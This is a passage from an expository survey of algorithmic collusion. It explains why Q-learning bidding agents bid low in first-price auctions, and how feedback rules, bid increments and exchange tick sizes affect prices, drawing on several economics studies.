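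Dominance does not seem to explain why the agents compete under second-price rules, although bidding high is a dominant strategy there and an agent can learn it without tracking its rival. The test used hybrid auctions, in which the winner pays w times the losing bid plus (1 − w) times their own. (The paper writes this weight in terms of α, which here stands for the learning rate.) A w of 1 gives a second-price auction, and a w of 0 gives a first-price auction. For any w below 1 there is no dominant strategy, because the best reply to a bid below 0.95 is to go one step above it. If dominance explained the competition, it should have broken down as soon as w dropped below 1. But the agents still reached competitive bids every time when w was close to 1, and low bids became more common only gradually as w fell.

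Profitable deviations are also scarcer under first-price rules, but this seems to explain little of the difference in bidding. An agent bidding 0.2 that tries 0.8 earns less than before, so random experiments may too rarely find the better bids. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz limited experiments to one step above or below the current bid, so that one of the two possible experiments was profitable under either rule, the results barely changed.

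Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether agents in second-price auctions bid high only because they never happen to find low bids. They started both agents in each auction format at 0.4 and made a quarter of their early bids random. The second-price agents still climbed back to competitive bids, while the first-price agents stayed low, though not necessarily at 0.4.

The remaining explanation is how the winner behaves after a deviation. Suppose Ann's agent tries some higher bids and starts to win every round. Under first-price rules, its table soon ranks 0.25 above 0.40 and 0.40 above 0.55, so it drifts down to one step above Ben's bid. Under second-price rules, every winning bid earns the same 0.8, so it may well stay at 0.7 or 0.9. Ben's agent, now losing every round, can get back to winning half the time by bidding 0.25 under first-price rules, but has to go up to 0.7 or 0.9 under second-price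 rules. The next bid that both agents settle on therefore tends to be lower in the first-price auction.

To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the agents an artificial downward pull. With a probability that started at 62% and faded out, an agent chose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to that of its best bid. Bids then tended to end up below the competitive level in second-price auctions too. This shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids, but not that it causes them under first-price rules. The hybrid auctions add some support for that, because a winner who lowers their bid by one step saves (1 − w) × 0.05, so the pull grows smoothly as w falls, and low bids also became gradually more common.

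### The cycle of low bids

The low bids are never stable while the agents keep experimenting, because constant bids can last only at an equilibrium, which in this auction is 0.90 or 0.95. The bids cycle instead, and the Q-learning formula shows why.

When both agents bid the same amount b for a long time, each agent's entry for b approaches (1 − b) / (2(1 − γ)). If γ is 0.99, the entry approaches 40 for a bid of 0.2 and 37.5 for a bid of 0.25.

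1. Both agents bid 0.2 and their entries for it are near 40. Now and then Ann's agent tries 0.25 at random and wins outright. Each such trial moves the entry for 0.25 towards 0.75 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.35. Once that entry overtakes the one for 0.2, her agent switches.
2. Ben's agent now loses every round. Its entry for 0.2 sinks until some other bid looks better, and it starts to search. If it lands above Ann's bid, her agent starts losing and searches in turn. Things calm down only when both tables favor the same bid, say 0.25.
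3. Each agent now wins half the time at 0.25, so its entry for that bid slides towards 37.5. Ann's agent has hardly bid 0.2 since it left, so its entry for 0.2 is still close to 40 and soon looks better again. Ben's entry for 0.2 also stopped falling once his agent stopped using it. With some luck both go back down at about the same time, and the cycle starts again.

In the long simulation, Banchio and Skrzypacz saw long periods of equal bids separated by short bursts of searching. After a search, the agents could settle on a higher bid than before. In one case, they went from both bidding 0.2 to both bidding 0.3.

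The agents would earn most if both bid 0.05, but they rarely settle on that bid. It almost never wins while the other agent is bidding at random, so each agent's estimate of its payoff falls before both can choose it together. Banchio and Skrzypacz confirmed this by adding bids between −0.3 and 0, which can never win. With these added, a bid of 0.05 wins almost 30% of the time against a random rival instead of 5%, and the agents settled on the lowest bids more often.

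A reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept, also makes bids below it useless. With a reserve of 0.2, the agents' final bids looked like the earlier ones with everything under 0.2 cut off, rather than all shifted up by 0.2. A modest reserve therefore rules out the lowest prices but has little effect on the rest.

### Spontaneous coupling

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) traced this kind of cycle to what they named spontaneous coupling, which is not specific to auctions. Their simplest example is a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to keep it or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when both keep their money. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets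 $3.80. Keeping the money is therefore a dominant strategy.

Q-learning agents without memory nevertheless invested most of the time when g was high. While both invest, an agent that occasionally experiments with keeping its money earns $3.80, so the estimated value of keeping rises until one agent switches. The other soon follows, because investing alone pays only $1.80. Now both earn $2, and their estimates for keeping drop quickly. Their estimates for investing hardly change, because the agents rarely try it during this phase, so they still reflect what investing paid when both did it. Both agents then return to investing at nearly the same time, so neither learns how badly investing pays when the other keeps its money. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates rise and fall together, which is why this is called "coupling".

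More experimentation breaks the pattern. For an idealized version in which learning is continuous and both agents start with the same table, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that joint investing can persist only if the share of random choices ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g is 1.8, the threshold is about 0.67, so the agents would have to act at random about two-thirds of the time to be sure of learning the dominant strategy. When g is 1.1, the threshold is about 0.095, so the 10% rate of random action in the simulations is just enough.

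Random choices matter here because they determine how evenly an agent learns. A Q-learning agent corrects the entry for its favorite action almost every round and its other entries only when it experiments. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that the coupling disappears when the agent updates all its entries at the same rate. (A later section takes up what theorems of this kind can guarantee.)

By their account, second-price rules also offer only limited protection. They simulated two advertisers bidding in separate second-price auctions for three search keywords: each advertiser's brand name and one neutral term. The agents chose only which auctions to enter and always bid their true value. Entering all three was a dominant strategy. Both agents learned to do so in more than half of the 50 runs, but in 18 runs each stayed out of the auction for the other's brand name, which doubled each advertiser's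 expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 a round.

Stale estimates can thus make a collusive arrangement look attractive under either payment rule, but the rule affects how easily the agents return to it. In the 19-bid auction, a winner had no reason to lower its bid again under second-price rules. In the keyword game, each agent had only eight combinations, which probably made it easier for both to choose the old split again.

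Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza do, because the results look just like those of bidders who punish each other for deviating. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) attributes the same findings to "statistical errors of Q-learning's misspecified model", meaning that each agent estimates the value of its bids as if other bidders' behavior had no effect on that value. The two descriptions are compatible, because the low bids amount to tacit collusion and result from an estimation error. Competition authorities that look for monitoring and retaliation would not find any.

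### Telling bidders what would have won

If stale entries keep bids low, then refreshing them should help, and the seller can make that possible through the feedback rule. In their second main experiment, Banchio and Skrzypacz told each agent the lowest bid that would have won, which with two bidders is simply the other agent's bid. The agent can then work out what each of its 19 bids would have earned in that round. It updates all of them at once:

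Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + α[R(a) + γ max Q], for every bid a

This formula differs from the earlier one only in replacing r, the reward for the bid the agent made, with R(a), the amount bid a would have earned against the rival's actual bid. In 500 simulations of first-price auctions, agents using this rule bid close to the one-shot equilibrium.

Suppose both agents have moved from 0.3 up to 0.4. Without the feedback, the entry for 0.3 stays near 35, its value when both bid 0.3, while the entry for 0.4 falls towards 30, so the agents go back down. With the feedback, each agent computes every round that 0.3 would have earned nothing, that 0.4 earns 0.3 on average and that 0.45 would have earned 0.55. The term γ max Q is the same for every bid, so only R(a) affects how the bids rank in the long run. The entry for 0.3 falls below the others, the entry for 0.45 becomes the highest, and the agents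 keep outbidding each other one step at a time until they are near 0.95. Occasionally both try lower bids at once and bidding drops, but then it climbs again.

The better-informed agents are much worse off. Each earns 0.05 or less a round at average prices of 0.90 or 0.95, while each agent without the extra information earns 0.38 at an average price of 0.24. Banchio and Skrzypacz say the extra information makes the agents shortsighted. R(a) holds the rival's current bid fixed, so it doesn't account for how outbidding the rival today leads both agents to bid higher later.

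Google began telling bidders the minimum bid to win when it switched its display auctions to first-price rules. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that, for the sale of a single item, this number is just enough for an agent to work out what all its other bids would have earned, and reveals nothing more about its rivals. The simulations suggest that this feedback protects sellers from some of the low bidding that first-price rules would otherwise lead to, but the effect depends on how the bidding programs use it. The simulated agents used it only to correct their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory could also use it to detect and punish rivals that deviate from low bidding.

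### When more information lowers revenue

*Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, uses agents of that kind and finds that giving bidders more information lowers the auctioneer's revenue. A search engine sells two advertising slots next to its results. The top slot brings five clicks and the other brings two. Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1. The slots are sold in a generalized second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the other, and each pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below.

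With full information, the agents saw everyone's bids from the previous round. They used these bids to update all their entries and also remembered them, so they could bid differently depending on what the others had just done. With limited information, an agent saw only its own reward, had no memory and updated only the entry for the bid it had made. Average revenue was 7.20 with full information and 8.76, or 22% more, with limited information.

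Most of the difference comes from the middle bidder, whose bid sets the price of the top slot. It bid 1.2 with full information and an average of 1.51 with limited information. When Decarolis and colleagues forced its bid up from 1.2 to 1.6 for one round, the lowest bidder responded by raising its own bid, which increases what the middle bidder pays. All the bidders returned to their old bids within two to five rounds. This looks like collusion sustained by punishment, which economists have studied mostly in pricing algorithms, the subject of a later section.

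Decarolis and colleagues also switched off parts of the agents' design to see which of them mattered.

| What the agents use | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| All bids, with memory and updates to every entry | 7.20 |
| Own last price as memory, updates only to the bid made | 7.79 |
| All bids, with memory and updates to every entry, but no weight on future rewards | 8.57 |
| Own reward only, no memory, updates only to the bid made | 8.76 |
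| Competitive benchmark | 10.00 |

The third version still updates every entry, but its revenue is statistically indistinguishable from that of the limited-information version. Revenue is also very close to that level in another version that updates every entry and gives weight to future payoffs but has no memory. So the combination of memory and patience (giving weight to future payoffs) lowers revenue, while updating every entry does not lower it by itself.

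The two sets of results can largely be reconciled because agents can use information about rivals' bids in two ways. They can correct their estimates, which makes bidding more competitive, and they can react to what their rivals did, which can make it less competitive. Banchio and Skrzypacz allowed only the first use, in a first-price auction where stale estimates had cost the seller most of its revenue. Decarolis and colleagues allowed both, in an auction based on second-price rules, where stale estimates had reduced revenue much less.

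But the results conflict on what to expect in practice. Decarolis and colleagues argue that an advertiser with full information has no reason to ignore past bids or future rewards. If that is right, real bidding programs would use Google's feedback in both ways, and its net effect on first-price auctions is uncertain. However, programs with memory needed millions of rounds to settle in these simulations, far more than programs without it.

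Google reveals the minimum winning bid in its first-price display auctions and keeps bids private in its search auctions. Both choices match the ones that raised revenue in the simulations. Google says it restricts search data to protect privacy, and simulations can't show its motives.

### Where the first-price result weakens

The original experiment used a very simple auction, with two identical agents and a fixed value. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) stresses that the evidence for low revenue comes from "specific implementations of symmetric Q-learning agents". Several later tests have varied the bidders, the values and the algorithm.

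When Banchio and Skrzypacz used three agents instead of two, low bids were less common in first-price auctions, and some runs ended at 0.95. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 eliminated those competitive runs, although the average bid stayed higher than with two agents. They also ran two agents against an outside bidder who bid at random between 0 and 1. If the agents had colluded perfectly, both would have bid 0.5, but they mostly bid 0.6 or 0.65 and so lost much of the gain from colluding. Giving the two agents different values, 1 and 0.83, changed little. First-price bids stayed low, and second-price bids clustered around the lower value.

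Rawat (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, ran the broadest test. In each of three experiments, 500 trials combined randomly chosen settings, including two, four or six bidders, different reserve prices and different versions of the algorithm. Each trial ran for up to 100,000 auctions. First-price rules lowered revenue in all three experiments, on a scale where an item is worth at most 1:

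- by 0.09 with Q-learning agents whose values were always 1
- by 0.12 with Q-learning agents whose values changed from round to round and could depend partly on what the other bidders knew
- by 0.21 with the same changing values and "bandit" algorithms, which favor bids that have paid well or that they have not yet tried enough to judge

The effect therefore keeps the same direction when values change, and it isn't limited to Q-learning. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also cites earlier work in which another common type of agent colluded in auctions. These agents minimize regret, which is how much more they would have earned with the best fixed bid. The size of the effect varies much more than its direction. A loss of 0.09 is far smaller than the 0.71 in the original experiment, mainly because Rawat's average includes many settings that favor competition.

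One of those settings is the way agents experiment. Banchio and Skrzypacz used ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent picks bids completely at random when it experiments. With Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries a bid more often the better it looks. In Rawat's first experiment, the seller earned 0.14 less under first-price rules with ε-greedy agents and 0.03 less with Boltzmann agents. In the second experiment, the difference between the two methods was larger, at 0.19. Spontaneous coupling could plausibly explain this, because a Boltzmann agent keeps trying the bids that are nearly as good as its favorite, so its estimates for those bids have less time to go out of date.

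Updating every entry at once also reduced the loss, from 0.12 to 0.07 in the first experiment, but it helped less than in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. Some of Rawat's agents could also remember the previous winning bid or the median of the others' bids, and neither significantly changed the loss. This is some evidence against the worry that feedback backfires in first-price auctions, although 100,000 rounds may be too few for agents with memory to learn to punish each other.

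More competition reduced the loss with Q-learning agents, as one would expect, but increased it with the bandit algorithms. Rawat has no firm explanation for this. A seller can't rely on attracting more bidders to reduce the loss unless they know which algorithms those bidders use.

The same concern has been raised about public procurement, where the buyer awards a contract to the firm that asks for the least. This is a first-price auction in reverse, since the winner receives the price it bid. Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, simulated such auctions for a US defense audience. Two Q-learning agents with no costs could bid any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1. The competitive bid is 1/6, but after 100,000 auctions the agents bid about 0.6 on average across 100 runs. With steps this large, 2/6 is also an equilibrium for two firms, because a firm that undercut to 1/6 would win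 the whole contract at half the price and earn no more. The agents therefore bid about two or four times the competitive level, depending on which equilibrium is the benchmark. With three firms, the average bid fell to 2/6.

Tai's agents remembered the previous round's bids and appear to have learned to punish undercutting. In one run, an agent that had bid 2/3 and been undercut by a bid of 1/2 would respond by bidding 1/6. Tai did not test a second-price version, so the results show that agents can collude in a procurement auction but not that the payment rule causes the collusion.

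The amount of practice these agents need also matters more in some markets than in others. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimated that the New York Times website alone could sell over 25 million ad views a day, so a million auctions is not much for an advertising program. A defense agency will not put the same contract out to tender 100,000 times, so a supplier's agent would have to learn to collude somewhere else first, or use an algorithm that learns much faster.

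## What do bid increments and price steps do?

The large steps in Tai's procurement auctions added an equilibrium at twice the competitive bid. Most markets set a minimum price step, called the bid increment on auction sites and the tick size on exchanges. The step is usually small compared with the price, but it can change what bidders gain from shading their bids and when sellers benefit from undercutting each other. Bidders have also used the digits between steps to send messages.

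### When the winner pays their own bid

In the earlier eBay example, Ann paid one increment more than Ben's maximum. But proxy bidding never charges a winner more than their own maximum, so the full rule is:

price = the smaller of (highest maximum) and (second-highest maximum + increment)

Suppose Ann enters a maximum of 100, Ben enters 98 and the increment is 5. Ben's maximum plus the increment is 103, which is more than Ann's maximum, so she pays 100. If she had entered 99, she would have won and paid 99. But if Ben had entered 60, she would have paid 65 whether she entered 99 or 100. The auction therefore follows the first-price rule when the winner's lead is smaller than the increment, and approximately the second-price rule otherwise.

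That gives Ann a reason to shade her bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to her and Ben's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Lowering her maximum by 1 saves her 1 whenever Ben's maximum is less than 5 below hers, which happens 5% of the time, for an average saving of 0.05. It also loses her the item about 1% of the time, and each loss costs her the difference between her value and her bid. The two effects balance at 95, so her best bid is exactly one increment below her value.

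Doing so raises her expected gain only from 45.125 to 45.25, or about 0.3%. A Q-learning agent would need a great many auctions to detect this difference, because its payoff in a single auction could be anything from 0 to 95.

People seem to respond anyway. *Effects of Minimum Bid Increments in Internet Auctions* (Tukiainen, 2013) reports a field experiment on Huuto.net, a Finnish site where sellers choose the increment. Tukiainen sold 144 department store gift cards, half worth €15 and half worth €50. Each week, 12 identical cards went on sale in separate five-day auctions, four at each of three increments: one cent, eBay's increment at that price, and either 50 cents or €1. The bidders didn't know they were in an experiment.

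| Card | Increment | Average price | Average number of bidders seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | €0.01 | €13.18 | 3.25 |
| €15 | €0.33 | €13.27 | 3.04 |
| €15 | €0.50 | €13.26 | 2.88 |
| €50 | €0.01 | €44.31 | 4.46 |
| €50 | €0.66 | €44.69 | 3.92 |
| €50 | €1.00 | €44.40 | 3.88 |

Huuto.net doesn't publish bidders' maximums, but in many auctions Tukiainen could work out the second-highest one from the final price. If people had bid their true values, these maximums would have been about the same at every increment. For both kinds of card, they were lower at the highest increment than at one cent, and chance alone would produce gaps that large less than 1% of the time. Maximums at the middle increment differed clearly from those at one cent only when Tukiainen left out the auctions won by the most successful bidder.

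Only 2% of the auctions ended with a lead smaller than the increment, which made the winner pay their own bid. This is consistent with shading, since bidders choose a maximum before they know how close the runner-up will be. But shading may not account for the whole drop. A larger increment also shuts out anyone whose value is just above the current price, which could lower the second-highest maximum even if everyone bid truthfully. Auctions with higher increments did attract fewer bidders.

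Tukiainen found that the middle increments raised the price by about 1% after controlling for the week and the winner. The effect of the highest increments was about half as large and not reliably different from zero. A seller therefore seems to do best with an increment above the minimum but not so high that it drives bidders away. However, only 13 people took part and one won about half the auctions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other sites.

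This experiment included no learning agents, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's hybrid auctions suggest that a larger increment would lead such agents to bid low more often. Low bids became more common in those auctions as the price depended more on the winner's own bid, and a larger increment makes the price depend on that bid more often.

### Messages in the last digits

When the price step is small, bidders can use the last digits of a bid to send messages to rivals. In 1996 and 1997 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, sold regional mobile phone licenses in simultaneous ascending auctions, and bidders could enter any dollar amount above the minimum. US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for lot 378, the license for Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. US West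 was using the last three digits to warn McLeod off Rochester, and McLeod stopped bidding there. McLeod then outbid US West in Iowa, so the threat cost US West nothing.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of preset amounts, so they could no longer put a lot number in a bid's digits. US West could still have threatened McLeod by raising the price of its Iowa licenses, and McLeod might have guessed why from the timing. Coarser price steps make such threats harder to interpret, which matters most when many licenses are on sale and a bidder might have several reasons to bid on any of them.

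The rule's effect would depend on the type of agent. A Q-learning agent that sees only its own payoffs can't read a message in a rival's bid. A language model agent that sees the bids as text might be able to, and might also know the story of lot 378.

Unusual digits in bids can also come from habit rather than an attempt to send a message. *Round Bidding in Auctions* (van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent, 2025) found that bidders favor round numbers, though less so as they gain experience, and that round winning bids are higher than average for the same item. Its median estimate is that 21% of bidders have this bias, which costs them nearly 10% of their expected gain. A regulator looking for coded messages would have to allow for such habits.

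### Do jump bids scare rivals off?

Bidders can also signal with the size of a raise. A jump bid is higher than it needs to be to take the lead, such as a raise from 20 to 50 when 21 would be enough. In one theory, rivals take it as a sign that the bidder is determined to win, so they give up early and the seller receives less. In *The impact of strategic jump bidding in residential English auctions*, a survey of 1,803 people about Norwegian home sales, most bidders named intimidation and signalling as the main motives for jump bidding.

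*Jump Bidding Strategies in Internet Auctions* offers a more innocent explanation. It argues that people jump because entering bids takes effort and they don't know who else will turn up. A few large bids take less time than many small ones. Records from hundreds of online auctions fit some of the theory's predictions.

The two explanations imply different effects on the seller, so limiting jumps can help to tell them apart. *Intimidation or Impatience?* reports a large field experiment with an online used-car auction company that varied how far a bid could exceed the current price. The effects on sellers' revenue were consistent with the cost-of-bidding explanation in Texas and the intimidation explanation in New York. The same limit can therefore have different effects in two markets run by the same company.

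Earlier studies compared auctions with and without jump bids, but bidders may jump more when an item interests them more, and that interest also affects the price. Delnoij, Rezaei and van de Rijt (2023), in *Jump bidding does not reduce prices*, avoided this problem by placing jump bids themselves and assigning them at random.

*The effect of jump bids on final prices in auctions* (van de Rijt, Delnoij and Rezaei, 2019) is the registered plan for a study of 1,200 diamond auctions on the collectibles site Catawiki, in matched groups of three. In each group, the researchers would stay out of one auction and open another with a jump bid of between 30 and 50. In the third, they would enter a similar maximum and let the site raise their bid step by step. All their bids would be far below the diamonds' estimated value.

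Delnoij and colleagues found that the jump bids had no effect on final prices. This is good evidence that early, low jumps don't scare bidders away, at least on this site. It is weaker evidence about jumps made near an item's full value, when rivals are closer to their limits and a large raise might make them stop.

A program can enter hundreds of small bids with almost no effort, so it has little innocent reason to jump. IESE, a business school, advises sellers to be wary of jump bids in auctions where bidding is this easy, giving online advertising as an example. But a jump bid can intimidate only a rival that draws conclusions from its size. It has no such effect on a program that stays in until the price reaches what the item is worth to its owner, so limiting jumps would do little for a seller who faces only such programs.

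### When does undercutting pay?

Suppose two sellers charge the same price and earn a margin of s on each sale. They split the customers evenly, so each earns s/2 per customer on average. If one of them lowers its price by the smallest step, t, it wins every customer and earns s − t on each. Undercutting therefore pays only if

s − t > s/2, which means s > 2t

The two sellers have a reason to undercut each other until the margin falls to 2 cents when the price step is 1 cent, but they can stop at 20 cents when the step is 10 cents. Neither seller needs to threaten the other or remember anything to stop there, because the first cut below 20 cents would lose money.

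Adding sellers lowers the margin at which undercutting stops being profitable. With n sellers, each starts with 1/n of the customers, and undercutting is profitable if s > t × n/(n − 1). The threshold is 1.5 steps with three sellers and about 1.1 steps with ten. It never falls below one step, because a seller that cuts its margin from one step to zero earns nothing.

The same arithmetic explains why Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, with bid steps of 0.05, had equilibria at 0.90 and 0.95. The winner's margin is two steps at 0.90 and one step at 0.95.

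A coarse step can also help sellers who do use threats. Suppose they hold the margin at 12 by threatening to drop the price to one step above cost forever if anyone undercuts. If the step is 1, a seller that undercuts earns 11 once and 0.5 a round afterwards, instead of 6 every round. The high margin holds if the discount factor γ is at least 0.48. If the step is 4, undercutting earns only 8 once and 2 a round afterwards, and a γ of 0.33 is enough. The larger step makes the punishment milder, but this matters less than the smaller reward for undercutting.

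All this assumes that customers always choose the lowest price and buy the same amount at any price. That fits a stock exchange better than a shop, and most research on price steps concerns market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is their margin and their customers' trading cost.

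Human market makers have been accused of widening the price step themselves. US shares once traded in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths in 70 of 100 actively traded securities, as Han (2021) recounts in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*. The dealers kept spreads at $0.25 or more by using only every second step. Several of them suddenly began using odd eighths as newspapers reported the finding, which makes a preference for round numbers a less likely explanation. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

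### Learning market makers

Han then tested whether learning agents respond to the undercutting condition. Two Q-learning market makers each chose between two margins, and the lower one won the trade. In one version the margins were 0.8 and 0.1, so undercutting from 0.8 lowered earnings from 0.4 to 0.1. In the other version they were 0.8 and 0.41, so undercutting raised earnings slightly, from 0.4 to 0.41.

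When all table entries started at zero, the agents in the first version settled on 0.8. In the second version, 8 of 10 runs ended at 0.41. But when Han started the entry for 0.8 slightly higher than the other, 8 of 10 runs ended at 0.8, even though undercutting was profitable. Starting values could also lead agents in the first version to the low margin if their learning rate fell quickly. The price step determines which outcomes are equilibria, but learning agents may settle on any equilibrium or, as here, on an outcome that is not one.

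Cartea, Chang and Penalva, in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, studied a whole range of tick sizes. In their model, two market makers offer to sell a share at some amount above its mid-price, up to a maximum of 2. The lower offer is more likely to win the trade but doesn't always do so, because orders may reach the exchange with different delays. A market maker that offers a while its rival offers b expects to earn

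a × e^(−μa) / (e^(−μa) + e^(−μb))

The parameter μ sets how much the lower price matters. If μ is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), an offer that is worse by 1 still wins one trade in five. If market makers could choose any price, the only equilibrium would be for both to offer 2/μ, or about 1.44.

Now suppose the tick is 1, so they can offer only 1 or 2. (Offering 0 earns nothing.) If both offer 2, each expects to earn 1, and undercutting would earn 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If both offer 1, each expects 0.5, and raising the offer would earn 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Neither change pays, so both pairs of offers are equilibria. More generally, for a tick of t, any permitted offer a is an equilibrium if

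2t / (e^(μt) − 1) ≤ a ≤ 2t / (1 − e^(−μt))

The range narrows as the tick shrinks.

| Tick size | Equilibrium offers when μ is 1.39 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 and 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| no minimum | 1.44 |

Cartea and colleagues studied which equilibrium the agents learn to reach by replacing their random learning with equations for its average path, then tracing that path from thousands of random starting points. With a tick of 1, 27% of the paths ended with both market makers offering 1 and 73% with both offering 2, so the average offer was about 1.73, well above 1.44. With a smaller tick, most paths ended at the permitted offer closest to the no-minimum price.

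Cartea and colleagues say agents tacitly collude whenever they settle above the lowest equilibrium. But with a tick of 1, an offer of 2 is also a one-shot equilibrium, so the coarse tick raises the competitive benchmark along with the price. An investigator would find each agent making its best response to the other, and the remedy would be to change the tick.

Whether shrinking the tick removes excess profit depends on the algorithm. Cartea and colleagues found that a smaller tick cut excess profit from 20–30% to about zero for several learning methods that provably settle on an equilibrium when there are two market makers and little experimentation. On their scale, 0% is the profit at the price with no minimum tick, and 100% is the monopoly profit.

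For ordinary Q-learning, excess profit fell only from 30–40% to 20–30%. The Q-learning agents often got stuck at different prices. In one case with a tick of 1, an agent offering 2 earned 0.24 while its rival, offering 1, earned 0.88. The first agent could have earned 0.5 by matching the lower offer, but its estimate of that offer's value was out of date and it rarely tried it.

A smaller tick also slows learning, because the agents have more prices to compare. In Cartea and colleagues' example, agents that update their quotes every millisecond need about 33 minutes to settle with a tick of 1. With a tick of 0.1, they need about eight and a half trading days, or 200 million updates. If they start from high prices, customers pay more in the meantime, and market conditions may well change before the agents settle.

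*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of agent and a model where market makers both buy and sell. The agents have vanishing internal regret, meaning that in the long run they couldn't have earned more by replacing every use of one quote with some other quote. Onger and Foscari proved that, under certain conditions on how the asset's value varies, the average prices of two such agents approach competitive prices as the tick shrinks towards zero. In their simulations, prices also moved towards competitive ones, but a slightly smaller tick sometimes left them slightly further away.

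A fine grid does not help if agents choose too randomly. Han gave two Q-learning agents ten margins from 0.1 to 1.0, and the only equilibrium was 0.1. With Boltzmann exploration and a fairly high level of randomness, the agents chose 0.3 most often, about 17% of the time, and chose 0.1 only 9% of the time. When the rival often picks a high margin by chance, a moderate margin earns more than the lowest one.

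### Ticks on real exchanges

In October 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began a two-year pilot that raised the tick from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies. Traders who had quoted a two-cent spread then had to quote a spread of at least five cents. Cartea and colleagues cite studies of the pilot as evidence that trading suffers when the tick keeps the spread wide. This agrees with their model, but the pilot covered all traders at once, so we can't tell from it how learning agents in particular responded.

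An exchange can gain customers by cutting its tick even if the market as a whole would be better off without the cut. In 2009, newer European trading venues set their ticks on Scandinavian shares below those of the shares' home exchanges. Traders on the new venues could then beat a home exchange's best price by less than that exchange's tick, which drew orders to the new venues. The home exchanges cut their ticks too, before the industry agreed on common ones.

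That can happen because very small ticks have a drawback that the models above leave out. On most exchanges, the order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the earliest order trades first. Suppose one trader offers to sell at 100. If the tick is 0.00001, a second trader can offer 99.99999 and go to the front of the queue at practically no cost. The buyer saves almost nothing, and the first trader loses the sale. Traders who expect this have less reason to post a good price early, where everyone can see it and respond.

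*When Bigger is Better* (Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec, 2022) studies a cryptocurrency exchange that raised its tick from a similarly insignificant size. After the change, traders undercut each other less and offered larger amounts at the quoted prices. Trading costs fell for both small and large investors, and prices became less volatile in the short term. This improvement is the opposite of what one would expect from the undercutting calculation alone.

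The two results are consistent if the exchange's original tick was far too small to affect anyone's margin. Doubling a tick of 0.00001 does nothing to protect a wide spread, but a large enough increase makes a trader give up a meaningful amount of margin to get ahead of other orders.

A coarse tick makes traders compete on speed instead of price. When many traders would like to offer a better price but the tick doesn't allow it, they all quote the same price, and the earliest order is filled first. Cartea and colleagues cite work by Yao and Ye in which faster traders profit from getting to the front of such queues. Trading in batches is meant to stop this race for speed.

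### Is there a best step?

The evidence suggests that the best step lies between the extremes, but it doesn't identify one size that suits every market. In a proxy auction, the seller gains from the increment itself but loses when bidders shade their bids or stay away. Tukiainen couldn't calculate the best increment even for identical gift cards, because it depends on how many people might bid and what they would pay, neither of which a seller observes.

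On an exchange, the tick has to be small compared with the spread that competition would produce, but large enough that jumping the queue costs something. In Onger and Foscari's model, the competitive spread grows in proportion to how much the asset's value varies. A tick that leaves plenty of room for competition in a volatile share may therefore be too coarse for a stable one. Since 2018, EU rules have set a share's tick according to its price and how often it trades, which accounts for some of these differences.

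Cartea and colleagues warn that setting the tick from the spread traders actually quote could backfire when the traders are learning agents. Suppose a regulator wants the spread to be two ticks wide and widens the tick to reach that target. The wider tick creates new equilibria with higher prices, and the agents may settle on one where the spread is three ticks wide. The regulator would then have to widen the tick again, and each correction would raise the cost of trading.

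## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

The market makers in the tick-size studies sold identical shares, so a slightly better price could win most of the trades. But a shop that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers, because people have tastes and habits. Online sellers can also see each other's prices and change their own many times a day. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether programs that set these prices would learn to keep them high. Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies behind them. Most later studies either reuse their market or dispute the conclusions drawn from it.

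### A market with two sellers

In each round, two sellers set their prices at the same time, and each unit costs a seller 1. The first seller's share of the shoppers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the final 1 represents shoppers who buy nothing. The smaller μ is, the more readily shoppers switch to the cheaper product. Calvano and colleagues set it to 0.25.

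In the one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits per round:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that a seller charging the monopoly price can earn more for one round by undercutting the other seller at 1.66, which reduces the other seller's profit.

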